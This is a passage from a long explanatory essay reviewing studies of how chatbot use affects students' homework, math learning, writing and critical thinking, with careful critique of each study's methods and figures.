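The losses were largest in politics and geography, although students used AI most for math (66% of users) and English (55%), and only 30% to 40% used it for any other subject. This is surprising if chatbots do harm by replacing homework in a subject, since math and English should then have suffered most. Perhaps a chatbot can write a complete answer to a politics question while a math student still has to follow the steps, or perhaps students who outsource homework in one subject stop making an effort in others. The study's data can't show which explanation is right. Experiments on math and programming, which make up most of the research, may therefore miss the subjects with the largest losses.

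Boys lost more than girls mainly because they used AI for more hours. Teachers told the researchers that students in the upper grades have more supervised work and less freedom to use AI, which is probably why those students lost less. AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak students because strong students lost more.

The difference between light and heavy users is consistent with AI causing the loss, but students chose how much to use it, and those who used it five hours a week may also have been losing interest in school.

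### Students who kept up their study time

After more than five months of use, 81% of users finished their homework in under 50 minutes per assignment, got high homework scores and did badly on exams, a pattern the researchers call homework outsourcing. Half of all users at that stage took less than 45 minutes, which they count as full outsourcing. The remaining 19% of users spent about as long on homework as students without AI and did about as well on exams.

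In *AI's learning penalty is avoidable*, Miller (2026) concludes from this group that learning takes work and that AI doesn't have to replace that work. Riley instead concludes from the same paper that teenagers are willingly handing their thinking to a machine while adults fail to stop them.

Miller is right that some students used AI without losing anything, but this doesn't show that AI is harmless. AI seems to have hurt the others mainly by cutting their homework time, so comparing students with equal homework time leaves out most of the harm. If 100 students start using AI, 19 of them lose nothing, and the average loss across all 100 is 20%, then the other 81 must have lost an average of about 25%.

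It is also unclear whether the 81% would recover if they spent more time on homework. The two groups had similar exam scores before they used AI, so the students who kept working were probably not simply better students. But earlier scores do not show whether their parents checked on them or whether they knew how to use a chatbot as a tutor. Strömberg and colleagues say that the link between homework time and exam scores should not be read as cause and effect. More supervision could help if parents made the difference, but longer hours alone might not if the difference was skill with chatbots. Students who copy answers can also record more homework time without doing more work.

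Even careful AI users got no higher exam scores than students without AI who spent the same time on homework, though their homework scores were higher. If the chatbot had explained things better than a textbook, they should have learned more in that time. AI use also seems to have led the hardest workers to spend less time on homework. Among students without AI, those who spent longest on homework did best on exams, but after six months of use no AI user spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment.

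Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those who scored higher on homework scored lower on exams. The study suggests that parents and teachers should watch how much time and effort students put in instead of relying on homework scores.

### Word problems and graph problems

The American study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), used records from ALEKS, an online math program with more than four million students a year, instead of a questionnaire. It compared the time students spent on different types of problem, rather than comparing types of student. A student can paste a word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students had changed for some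 other reason, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, the time they spent on both types should have changed together.

The records cover 3.2 million pieces of student work from mid-2015 to autumn 2025. The time students spent on graph problems stayed about the same throughout, but the time they spent on word problems began to fall after ChatGPT's release and fell further each quarter.

The researchers worked with the logarithm of time, which turns a steady percentage decline into a straight line. For college students the slope of that line was −0.0284 per quarter. Since e^(−0.0284) ≈ 0.972, word problems took about 2.8% less time each quarter, relative to graph problems. Over the 11 quarters after the release, this adds up to

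e^(11 × −0.0284) = e^(−0.312) ≈ 0.73

By the end of the study period, students were spending 26.9% less time on word problems, according to the paper. The time per problem fell from about four minutes to less than three, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. The drop was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. Older students do more of their work unsupervised.

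The 27% fall could come from a small share of students rather than all of them, because an average of logarithms reacts strongly to very short times. If students normally take four minutes, about one in eight pasting in answers within 20 seconds would produce the whole fall. The researchers think that a minority who spend only seconds pull the averages down.

Before ChatGPT, high school and college students were slowly taking longer on word problems relative to graph problems. That trend reversed after ChatGPT, so the simple comparison may understate the drop. Assuming the old trend would have continued, the researchers estimated drops of 35.8% for college and 37.0% for high school. They kept the smaller figures from the simple comparison as their main result because those are more cautious. They also warn that the earlier trend, which was not consistently upward, might not have continued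 even without ChatGPT.

### The same problems under supervision

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to decide which math course new students should take. Some students take it under supervision and others take it on their own. Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed how long students took to give 12.2 million answers. Over 11 quarters, unsupervised students became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students didn't become faster at all. If students had simply got better at word problems or at typing answers, both groups should have become faster, so chatbot use is by far the most likely explanation.

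The supervised tests also measure what students had learned. Colleges often let students practice in ALEKS and then retake the test. The researchers used only the one question in 30 that the program chose at random, because it picks the others to suit each student, which would distort a comparison over time. On the random questions, the odds of answering correctly fell by 25% for word problems relative to graph problems over the 11 quarters.

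Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Students who get 67% of answers right have odds of 2. A 25% fall takes the odds to 1.5, which is a success rate of 60%, or about 7 percentage points lower. FutureEd describes the 25% fall as a drop from about 80% to about 60% correct, but that would cut the odds from 4 to 1.5, a fall of more than 60%. Starting from 80%, a 25% fall in the odds leads to 75%.

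The 25% fall is also uncertain. It is based on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, a tiny part of the data, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. As one check, the researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random, and a result this large came up about 6% of the time. A stricter version of the check gave about 3%.

On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could make students do better without supervision and worse with it. But the two changes could have separate causes. Chatbots surely explain the rise, because students could use them during the test. The fall under supervision might have another cause, such as weaker reading, which would hurt students on word problems but hardly affect graph problems. Some of these students had missed normal schooling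 during the pandemic. Scores on supervised tests showed no such decline before ChatGPT, but the records begin only in mid-2020, so there is little pre-ChatGPT data to check.

The researchers inferred chatbot use from how long students took and which problems they got right, without observing it directly. The study-time records and the placement tests come from different students, so the data can't show whether those who rushed through practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The result is unfavorable to a company that sells online homework, but the paper also recommends more problems that chatbots can't easily solve, which McGraw Hill could supply. Chatbots may soon solve those too, since newer AI systems can read images and operate a web browser.

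The 25% fall in the odds is equivalent to a loss of about 0.16 SD by a standard conversion, close to the loss in Turkey. The Chinese loss in math was five times as large, partly because the Chinese figure covers only AI users, while the American figure averages over all students, including those who never used AI. But even the top of the plausible American range is only about 0.32 SD, so American AI users could have lost as much as the Chinese users only if they were a minority of the American students.

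## What chatbots do to student writing

ChatGPT often got algebra wrong in its first months, but it could write essays from the start, so the earliest alarm was about writing. *The College Essay Is Dead* (Marche, 2022) appeared in The Atlantic six days after the release. Stephen Marche, a former Shakespeare professor, wrote that the undergraduate essay had been the center of humanities teaching for generations and that software could now produce it. His example was an opening paragraph about learning styles from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He leaned toward a B+ and wrote that it "reads like filler, but so do most student essays". He expected universities to take ten years to respond, with two for students to figure out the technology, three for professors to notice and five for administrators to decide what to do. He was about right on the students, since the great majority of British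 undergraduates were using AI for assessed work by 2025.

"The essay is dead" can mean that students no longer write their own essays, that they write worse on their own, or that their essays are all alike. Marche's article is mostly about automation, and the prediction that essays would become alike came from other critics. A study of coursework can show whether students still write their own essays, but only essays written without help can show whether their writing has got worse.

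### Are students still writing?

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy through an AI-text detector. Almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT looked AI-written. In 2025, 56% of applicants sent at least one essay that was mainly AI-generated, although all of them had signed a statement that they hadn't used AI. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among Americans.

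Applicants who used AI had not necessarily stopped writing. In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the program classed an average of 2.3 of their five essays as AI-written, and that category includes essays that a person drafted and a chatbot rewrote. The essays improved after ChatGPT came out, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and much less in content.

Enrolled students' writing shows similar signs of chatbot use. The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* (2025) describes an analysis of 4,820 psychology reports from a ten-year period. After 2022 the reports became more formal and positive and used a wider vocabulary, but grades and examiners' comments did not change. Reports from before ChatGPT's release changed in the same way when the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them. Use of "delve" and "intricate", two words that chatbots overuse, increased greatly until 2024 and then fell sharply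 in 2025, perhaps because students had learned to remove them. Mak's *Psychology Undergraduate Writing in the AI era* (2026) extended the analysis to more than 5,000 reports and noted that no student had reported using AI.

Changes in style can't show who did the writing, because a chatbot leaves much the same traces whether it polishes a student's draft or writes the whole text. Changes in length are slightly better evidence. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that the average essay answer in a free online course grew from about 150 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) after ChatGPT's release, with a sudden jump around March 2023. Students rarely start writing 50% more so suddenly, so chatbots probably produced a good part of the extra text.

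In an experiment at Middlebury by Contractor and Reyes, students with access to ChatGPT were free to use it. A detection program classed about 29% of the text they submitted as AI-generated, against 7% in the group without access, so most of the text was still the students' own. Conversation logs showed that 29% of the students with access had asked ChatGPT to draft something, but only 17% said so in a questionnaire a week later. Other surveys of how students use chatbots probably undercount ghostwriting too.

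### Writing a second essay without the chatbot

If chatbots make students worse at writing, it should show when they write alone. A week after the first session, Contractor and Reyes had their students write another essay on the same topic, in 20 minutes and with no outside help. The question was new, so a student who had compared two methods of carbon capture might now have to discuss the barriers to using them. The students hadn't known a second round of tests was coming, and only 5% had looked anything up in between.

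Three or four graders with master's or doctoral degrees scored each essay from 0 to 10 without knowing which group had written it, and the researchers averaged their scores with those of an AI grader. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), compared with the students who had no AI. The first row covers everyone who was allowed to use AI, including those who didn't, and the other rows group students by how they used it.

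| Group | Test, same day | Essay, same day, AI allowed | Test, a week later | Essay, a week later, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access | +0.28 | +0.34 | +0.21 | +0.24 |
| Used AI as a tutor (46 students) | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Used AI both ways (20 students) | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Used AI as a ghostwriter (7 students) | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

On average, students who had written with ChatGPT wrote somewhat better without it a week later, contrary to the fear that they would write worse. In the first session, the AI group's essays were furthest ahead in organization, which a chatbot supplies easily. A week later, about half of that lead had gone, and the largest gains were in the use of evidence (0.35 SD) and clarity (0.27 SD). This suggests that the students had kept facts and examples and could explain them.

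Both groups worked for 35 minutes. Students without AI spent 53% of that time writing, and access to AI cut that share by about 5 percentage points, with nearly all of the difference going to reading and searching. Editing was the only writing activity that increased, presumably because some students were revising what ChatGPT had drafted. Students with AI also enjoyed the task more.

But the second essay was on the same topic as the first, so it tested knowledge of carbon capture as well as writing. A student who knows more about the topic will write a better essay even if her prose hasn't improved. To show that students had become better writers, the researchers would have needed an essay on an unfamiliar topic.

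### Why the ghostwriters' advantage vanished

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by what they had asked for. Those who used it as a tutor mostly asked it to explain things. One asked what the main technical challenges of gene editing were, which was most important, and how scientists might solve it. Those who used it as a ghostwriter asked for the essay itself. One pasted in the assignment, got 500 words back, edited them lightly and asked for a word count.

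Contractor and Reyes explain the results with their model of incentives. In the model, using a chatbot as a tutor makes reading more worthwhile, so students read more. Having it write the essay removes the reward for doing their own reading and writing. Students do this when the chatbot's essay would be much better than their own or when they place little value on the knowledge.

The ghostwriting group's first essays were much better than those of students without AI (by 1.5 SD), but the detector classed 86% of their text as AI-generated. They spent about a third less time reading and searching than the tutor group. When they had to write alone, they no longer had the chatbot's text and had little extra knowledge to replace it. Students who had used ChatGPT for both writing and explanations also handed in much better essays on the day, and a week later they scored about as well as the tutor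 group.

### How far to trust the Middlebury result

The ghostwriting group has only seven students, so the true effect on their second essay could be anywhere from about 1 SD worse to 0.7 SD better. It is also unclear who belongs in the group, because a language model that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in it. Contractor and Reyes classed 32% of AI users as ghostwriting in the July 2026 version of the paper and 9% in the October version. The July version also reported only a small and imprecise gain in essay quality when students had AI, while the October version reports a gain of 0.34 SD. The students were the same, so the difference must come from choices in grading and analysis.

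The gains a week later are also statistically weak. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a difference as large as the one on the second test about 7% of the time, and the one on the second essay about 8% of the time, while researchers usually look for less than 5%.

Cheating inflated scores on the first test somewhat. Students weren't allowed outside help, but about 11% of the AI group later admitted using it, compared with 1% of the others. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking explains 17% to 22% of the AI group's gain, but dropping the students who admitted it cuts the gain by nearly half, from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. In the second session, no student admitted to cheating and no proctor saw any.

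The students were also unusual. They attended Middlebury, a selective college, and averaged 1386 out of 1600 on the SAT, so they already wrote well enough to benefit from a good explanation. They did the task once, for pay, in a room with nothing else to do. A student at home can have a chatbot write the essay in two minutes and then go out. Contractor and Reyes say their result doesn't imply that wider use of AI will raise learning.

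### Learning to write from a chatbot's examples

A worked solution to an equation taught the Turkish students little, but a well-written text might teach more, because a reader can see what makes it good. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Coach not crutch*, with three randomized experiments on a total of about 7,200 adults recruited online. Participants first had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as keeping a text short and making it easy to skim. They then practiced by rewriting a bad cover letter, and finally rewrote another without help.

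In the first experiment, some participants practiced with an AI tool that instantly rewrote their letter according to the five principles. They typed about a quarter as much as those who practiced alone but scored 0.38 SD higher on the unaided test. The advantage was just as large the next day. When the researchers described the experiment to other people, most expected the opposite.

In the second experiment, the AI tool outperformed feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience by 0.20 SD. The third showed that the gain came from seeing the AI's writing, because participants who looked at a letter it had rewritten, without practicing, improved as much as those who had practiced with the tool.

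These gains are partly a product of the scoring. The researchers had an OpenAI model score the letters on the five principles that the AI tool applies. The differences were much smaller when people compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview. In the first experiment, letters by people who had practiced with AI won 54% of the time, against 50% for those who had practiced alone. In the second, they did no better than letters by people who had worked with an editor. Practicing alone was also a weak comparison, since four minutes of it taught people no more than no practice.

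A cover letter is short and has fixed conventions, most of which one good example can show, but a finished essay on the causes of the First World War doesn't show how its author found an argument. Lira and colleagues say their result may not carry over to math or programming, and each person in their study used the AI only once. Someone who has a chatbot rewrite every letter for a year may stop looking at what it changed.

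Using AI for feedback is more cautious because the student still writes the text. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports that, in a large undergraduate course, students who got feedback written with the help of an AI tool improved their drafts more than those who got feedback from humans alone, but did no better on a later test. The test covered the knowledge the assignment was meant to teach, so it is weak evidence about writing skill.

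Studies of younger students and of people writing in a second language have had similar results. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In an experiment by Meyer and colleagues, 459 German secondary students revised their texts better and were more motivated when they had feedback from a chatbot, but this doesn't show how well they would write their next text alone. Another experiment randomly assigned 150 Chinese university students to use ChatGPT, an older automatic feedback program or no tool. The ChatGPT group got the highest writing scores, but their view of themselves as future writers in a foreign language got worse.

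The main gap in the evidence is on very weak writers and young children. Meyer told The Hechinger Report that AI tools could harm children who haven't yet learned the basics of writing. That is plausible, since a child who can't yet build a sentence gets little from seeing a polished one, but none of these experiments included such children.

### Do essays become alike?

Suppose thirty students each ask a chatbot for three arguments for an essay on car-free cities, and it gives most of them the same three. Each student may hand in a better essay than she would have written alone, but most of the essays will make the same arguments.

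Doshi and Hauser (2024) found in an early experiment on short fiction, summarized in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), that ideas from a language model made individual stories better but also more alike. Padmakumar and He had earlier found that argumentative essays also became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied.

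To measure similarity, researchers usually have a program turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then compare two lists by their cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the lengths of the two lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares. For two very short lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3), both lengths are 5, and the similarity is

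(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

A similarity of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction, and a similarity near 0 means the texts are unrelated. At Middlebury, the average similarity was 0.16 for essays on different topics, 0.72 for essays on the same topic that answered different questions, and 0.79 for essays that answered the same question.

Contractor and Reyes found no sign that AI made the essays more alike. Access to ChatGPT raised the similarity between essays by 0.003, while essays answering the same question were 0.07 more similar than essays answering different ones. Even the top of the plausible range for ChatGPT's effect is only about a quarter of that gap. A week later, when everyone wrote alone, the effect of earlier access was zero.

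The Middlebury researchers suggest that their essays didn't become more alike because the open-ended questions left room for many answers. But the argumentative essays in Padmakumar and He's experiment were open-ended too, and they did become more alike. It seems more likely that the Middlebury essays had little room to become more alike, because all the students had the same short introductory text and their essays were already close to it. Most of them also used ChatGPT for explanations and wrote the essay themselves. The measure mainly picks up content, so it could also miss a shared chatbot style in essays that make different points.

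Inoshita and colleagues looked at structure. They had an OpenAI model improve each of 1,375 student essays on two topics in response to three different requests, and had another model score the essays on six features. They then compared the spread of scores before and after. The essays got better, and the spread of scores for how well their parts hang together shrank by 70% to 78%. But scores for range of viewpoints became more spread out, as did scores for depth of argument when the request asked specifically for stronger arguments and counterarguments.

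No student took part in the rewriting, so this shows what a chatbot does to essays if students accept everything it offers. Less variation among the essays isn't necessarily bad. If half of a class writes muddled paragraphs and a chatbot fixes them, the essays become more alike because fewer are muddled. Inoshita and colleagues say this kind of sameness may be useful.

Real coursework shows a similar pattern. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, analyzed 1,619 reports from an introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University. They found that students' style had moved closer to that of chatbots, especially in the opening and closing parts. It had also moved closer to the style of published statisticians, which the course is supposed to teach. Teachers may mind similar introductions less than similar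 interpretations of the data.

Chatbots make students' texts more alike when they supply the ideas or the wording, but they seem to do this much less when students use them for explanations. There is no good evidence that the similarity persists when students write without them.

### Years of writing with chatbots

In *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, students who had used AI for essays showed no loss when they wrote without it two weeks later, the longest gap in these experiments. Critics worry about slower harm, such as a student who has AI write her essays at 14 and still can't build an argument at 20. No study seems to have followed the same students' unaided writing for years.

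The Warwick reports cover a decade, but students wrote them with whatever help they liked, so the reports don't show how well anyone writes alone. The Chinese county study followed students' closed-book exams for up to 30 months and found losses in Chinese and English, but it didn't separate writing from the rest of the exams. To track unaided writing, researchers would have to collect supervised essays from the same students every year, on topics they hadn't prepared, and the students who were 14 when ChatGPT came out are already 18.

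## Whether chatbots weaken critical thinking

A student who lets a chatbot build her argument may lose practice in arguing as well as in writing. In *Generative AI Perceptions* (2023), a university survey from within months of ChatGPT's release, employees and students named critical thinking and problem solving as the areas that ChatGPT would harm most.

The worry that chatbots weaken critical thinking combines three claims: that students think less while using a chatbot, that they become worse at thinking critically without one, and that they misjudge how much they know. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for another, since a student who has a chatbot summarize one article hasn't lost the ability to read the next one.

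### What critical thinking is

The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham, in *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, calls thinking critical if it is novel, self-directed and effective. A student who repeats her textbook's view that a source is unreliable is only remembering someone else's judgment. A student who follows a chatbot's reasoning may understand all of it, but she isn't directing it. Effective thinking is the hardest part to teach, because what counts as effective depends on the subject. Historians, for example, ask where a document came from and look for others that support it, according to MindShift. In science, a document's source matters less than whether its authors followed the scientific method.

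Willingham (2008), in *Critical Thinking*, rejects the idea of a set of skills that people can use in any context. He notes that three-year-olds can think critically and that trained scientists can fail to. A student may learn from her teachers that she should look at an issue from several perspectives, but she can't do that for the outbreak of the First World War if she doesn't know what the Austrian government wanted. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner likewise says in a *Nature* feature that critical thinking has to be analyzed subject by subject, since a neurologist, for instance, isn't necessarily good at heart cases. 张 (2026) summarized the feature for a Chinese newspaper in *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？*.

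Training in critical thinking helps within a subject. American Educator's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* describes an experiment in which students who learned principles of critical thinking did better on a test of evaluating evidence in psychology than students who learned principles of memory. Research on whether such training carries over to new kinds of problems is less encouraging.

If Willingham is right, a general decline in critical thinking is hard to measure, because there may be no single ability that could decline. A history test would show a drop if students knew less history, even if they reasoned as well as ever. General tests try to avoid this, such as the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which has 25 multiple-choice and 25 written questions about realistic situations. But they could miss a loss in the subject for which a student used the chatbot. Some of the feared loss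 may also be the learning loss that exams already show, since a student who has a chatbot do her history homework has less knowledge to think with.

### Thinking less while using a chatbot

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, recruited participants online and asked each for three real examples of tasks they had used it for. They collected 936 usable examples, from writing marketing texts to preparing a leaflet for diabetes patients. The workers said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

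They also compared how much effort six mental activities took with and without AI. They reported that understanding and organizing ideas took less effort with AI in 79% of the examples, and that breaking down a problem took less in 72%. They said judging quality took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples and more in 16%, presumably because they had to check the answer.

Workers who trusted the AI more with a task were less likely to say they had thought critically about it. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a change of −0.69 in the log odds). For a worker with the average chance of 59%, one more point would mean a chance of about 42%. Workers with more confidence in their own ability were more likely to report critical thinking, with odds about 30% higher for each point.

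Less effort does not always mean worse thinking. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who report less effort may be thinking just as much but finding it easier with help, handing the thinking over, thinking less, or mistaking less work in general for less critical thinking. Some workers skipped critical thinking for sensible reasons, such as the task being trivial. Others had no time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job.

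The survey therefore supports the first claim to some extent, at least for working adults. It doesn't support the headline of Berger's (2025) Fortune article, *AI might already be warping our brains*, which presented the study as a warning that AI leaves judgment "atrophied and unprepared". Those words come from the study's introduction, which describes Bainbridge's older argument that when machines do the routine work, people get too little practice to cope with the exceptions. Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's judgment without AI.

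In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their use of generative AI, their trust in it and their habits in coursework, including how often they questioned evidence and considered other views. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation (SD) above average rated their critical thinking 0.41 SD lower, their reflection on their own understanding 0.66 SD lower, and their need to understand why things worked 0.21 SD lower.

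In a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, students who liked new technology, felt confident with computers and didn't mind risk used AI more and reported less critical thinking. The pattern was no weaker among students with more years at university or more experience with AI. The researchers suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who hand over thinking get worse at it and then need the chatbot more. But they surveyed students only once, so they couldn't measure whether anyone got worse, and they say their findings are associations, not causes.

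### The most quoted survey

Many claims that AI use lowers critical thinking come from *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025). Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited partly through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. People who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. Younger people used AI more than older people and scored lower.

The scores came from eight questions in which people rated themselves. One asked how often they critically evaluated their sources, and another asked how confident they were that they could tell fake news from real news. The paper refers to the Halpern assessment, but the study's questionnaire contains no reasoning problems with right or wrong answers.

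Four of the eight questions about critical thinking also asked about AI, for example whether people questioned the assumptions behind information from AI tools. Someone who distrusts AI will probably answer yes and also use it less. That would produce some of the correlation between AI use and lower scores even if AI had no effect on thinking. The question about AI use gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, and the questions about cognitive offloading asked about Google and smartphones, so little of this is specific to chatbots.

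The paper also reports inconsistent correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next. Squared, these mean that the two measures share either 24% or 46% of their variation. Another table is supposed to show that critical thinking scores differ with AI use, but it compares people only by education, gender, occupation and age. The journal corrected the paper in September 2025 but did not fix these inconsistencies. Nearly half of the respondents had a doctorate, so they were not typical of the British public, let alone of schoolchildren.

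### Why a correlation can't show that ability fell

Even a flawless survey of this kind would leave the reverse explanation open, which is that people who don't like to think critically use chatbots more. Suppose 100 students take a good reasoning test. Fifty of them enjoy checking claims and score 80, and the other fifty don't and score 60. Then ChatGPT comes out. Ten of the careful students and forty of the others become heavy users, and nobody's score changes. The averages are

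heavy users: (10 × 80 + 40 × 60) ÷ 50 = 64

light users: (40 × 80 + 10 × 60) ÷ 50 = 76

A researcher who surveyed them afterwards would find a gap of 12 points, although the chatbot had done no harm at all.

The survey by Choudhuri and colleagues fits the reverse explanation well, that students' thinking affects their use of AI. They describe the need for understanding as a stable difference between people, and a stable trait is more likely to be a reason for using a chatbot than a result of using one. Their statistical model assumes, based on their theory, that AI use affects thinking, but the students' answers can't show which affects the other.

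A third factor could also explain both reliance on ChatGPT and reduced reflection. Microsoft's review of classroom research mentions evidence that students rely on ChatGPT more when they have a heavy workload or have put things off. Such students would probably report less reflection even without a chatbot.

Another weakness is that Gerlich's questionnaire relied on self-ratings, which measure people's confidence in their own thinking, and people who think badly may not know it. In a study of young people in the Philippines, described by 张, 63% were confident they could recognize fake news, but only 26% could.

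### An experiment with training in reasoning

Researchers at Bocconi University in Italy avoided self-selection by assigning students to conditions at random. Their paper, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), reports on 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance who took part during class in November 2025. Some got ChatGPT, some got a short training in causal reasoning, some got both and some got neither. Causal reasoning here means explaining how and why one thing leads to another, and under what conditions it would not.

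The training was a game of 12 questions with worked examples and feedback. The other students played a similar game that taught no method. Everyone then wrote a recommendation of up to 180 words on how the university shop could reach former students and sell to them. Three master's students graded each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the effects compared with students who had neither ChatGPT nor the training.

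| What the researchers measured | Training only | ChatGPT only |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining why an idea would work | about +0.55 SD | no clear change |
| Saying when an idea might fail | about +0.85 SD | no clear change |
| Clear chain from cause to effect | about +0.15 SD | about +0.45 SD |
| Number of ideas | some increase | more than +0.5 SD |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | about +0.5 SD | small increase |
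| Distance from other students' ideas | increase | no clear change |
| Grade | slightly lower | +0.86 points |

ChatGPT raised the average grade from about 2.1 to almost 3, but the training didn't raise it. The grading rubric covered two marketing goals, awareness of the shop and use of it. Answers got lower grades than otherwise similar ones if they explained mechanisms, named conditions for failure, or were far from the usual ideas. If teachers grade this way, a student who has learned to question her own proposal gets no credit for it, while a chatbot's conventional proposal does well.

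Students who had both ChatGPT and training in a reasoning skill wrote answers with the clearest logic, and they kept the variety of ideas that the training had produced. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that students keep using such a skill even when a chatbot could do the task for them. That may be so, but the researchers had just taught the skill and explicitly asked students to use it. Students could have followed that instruction by telling ChatGPT to explain why each idea would work and when it would fail. The researchers acknowledge that they did not trace how students reached their answers.

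The experiment measured how well students performed with ChatGPT but didn't test their reasoning without it afterwards, so it can't show whether ChatGPT weakened or strengthened their thinking. Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the students with ChatGPT learned anything or just got better answers. The researchers also assigned 13 whole classes rather than individual students, so differences between classes may account for some of the smaller effects.

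Two of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, a third worked on the study while employed there, and a fourth was a paid contractor. The company's own summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (OpenAI, 2026), says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT", but the experiment gives no evidence on how many did. The paper makes more careful claims, and its finding that ChatGPT on its own did not make students explain mechanisms doesn't obviously promote the product.

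### Reasoning after the chatbot is gone

Testing the second claim requires taking the chatbot away and giving students something to reason about. A few of the experiments on learning did this, though critical thinking as such was not their subject. In the reading experiment by Liu and colleagues, adults answered questions that required drawing conclusions from a text, which is part of critical thinking. Those who had just lost access to their chatbot did worse than the control group, partly because they skipped more questions.

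In the Middlebury experiment, by contrast, students who had written with ChatGPT used evidence better when they wrote alone a week later. That fits Willingham's view that people think better about what they know. But the second essay was on the same topic, so the result doesn't show that they would judge evidence better on another topic.

Positive findings deserve the same suspicion as Gerlich's negative one. According to Microsoft's review, Deng and colleagues analyzed 69 experiments with ChatGPT from 2022 to 2024 and found a large benefit for learning overall. They advised caution, partly because the experiments relied on students' own reports to measure higher-order thinking.

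Longer studies have begun. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which students used ChatGPT as a thinking partner for a semester and researchers looked for gains in critical thinking from start to finish. Students may improve over a semester anyway, so such gains mean little without a similar group that didn't use the chatbot. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reports that OpenAI has built a set of measures to track how ChatGPT use affects students' persistence, motivation and creative problem solving over time. OpenAI plans to use these measures in large studies and has an obvious commercial interest in the results.

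A convincing test would randomly give some students a chatbot for a whole course, then give all the students supervised reasoning problems, some from the course and some from elsewhere. None of these studies has done that, so any claim about whether chatbots destroy the ability to think critically is still a guess.

### Thinking you know more than you do

The third claim has better evidence, some of it older than ChatGPT. 张 describes a 2021 study in which people who had searched Google tended to mistake what they found for their own knowledge. They then overestimated how well they could answer questions without the internet. In a 2023 follow-up, people who had searched for explanations online became more confident in their ability to explain.

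A chatbot could make this mistake easier. Someone using a search engine still has to choose pages, compare them and notice that they disagree, and each of these steps can reveal a gap in what she knows. A chatbot gives her one fluent answer, and if she follows every sentence, she may think she could explain it herself.

Several experiments fit this account. Urban and colleagues, whose work Microsoft's review summarizes, asked students to think of improvements to a toy. Students with ChatGPT were more confident in their abilities than those without it, and the more useful they found it, the more they overrated the quality and originality of their work. Overconfident students without ChatGPT also overrated their work, so the chatbot didn't create the problem. In experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students who learned to program with a chatbot afterwards overestimated their skills. Students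 who knew the least at the start learned the least with it.

In Turkey, too, the students who practiced with GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less. But the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment and the Middlebury students who had just used ChatGPT had fairly accurate impressions of how AI affected their learning. Both groups were unusually able or experienced, and people who already know something about a subject may more easily notice what they are missing.

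Overconfidence can harm a student's learning even if using a chatbot doesn't weaken her reasoning. A student who believes she understands photosynthesis stops studying it, and she may not find out that she was wrong until the exam. A simple remedy is to close the chatbot and try to write the explanation from memory, but students don't always welcome such effort. Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University, found that some preferred ChatGPT's ready answers to AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning, because explaining took longer (张).

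### What professors expect

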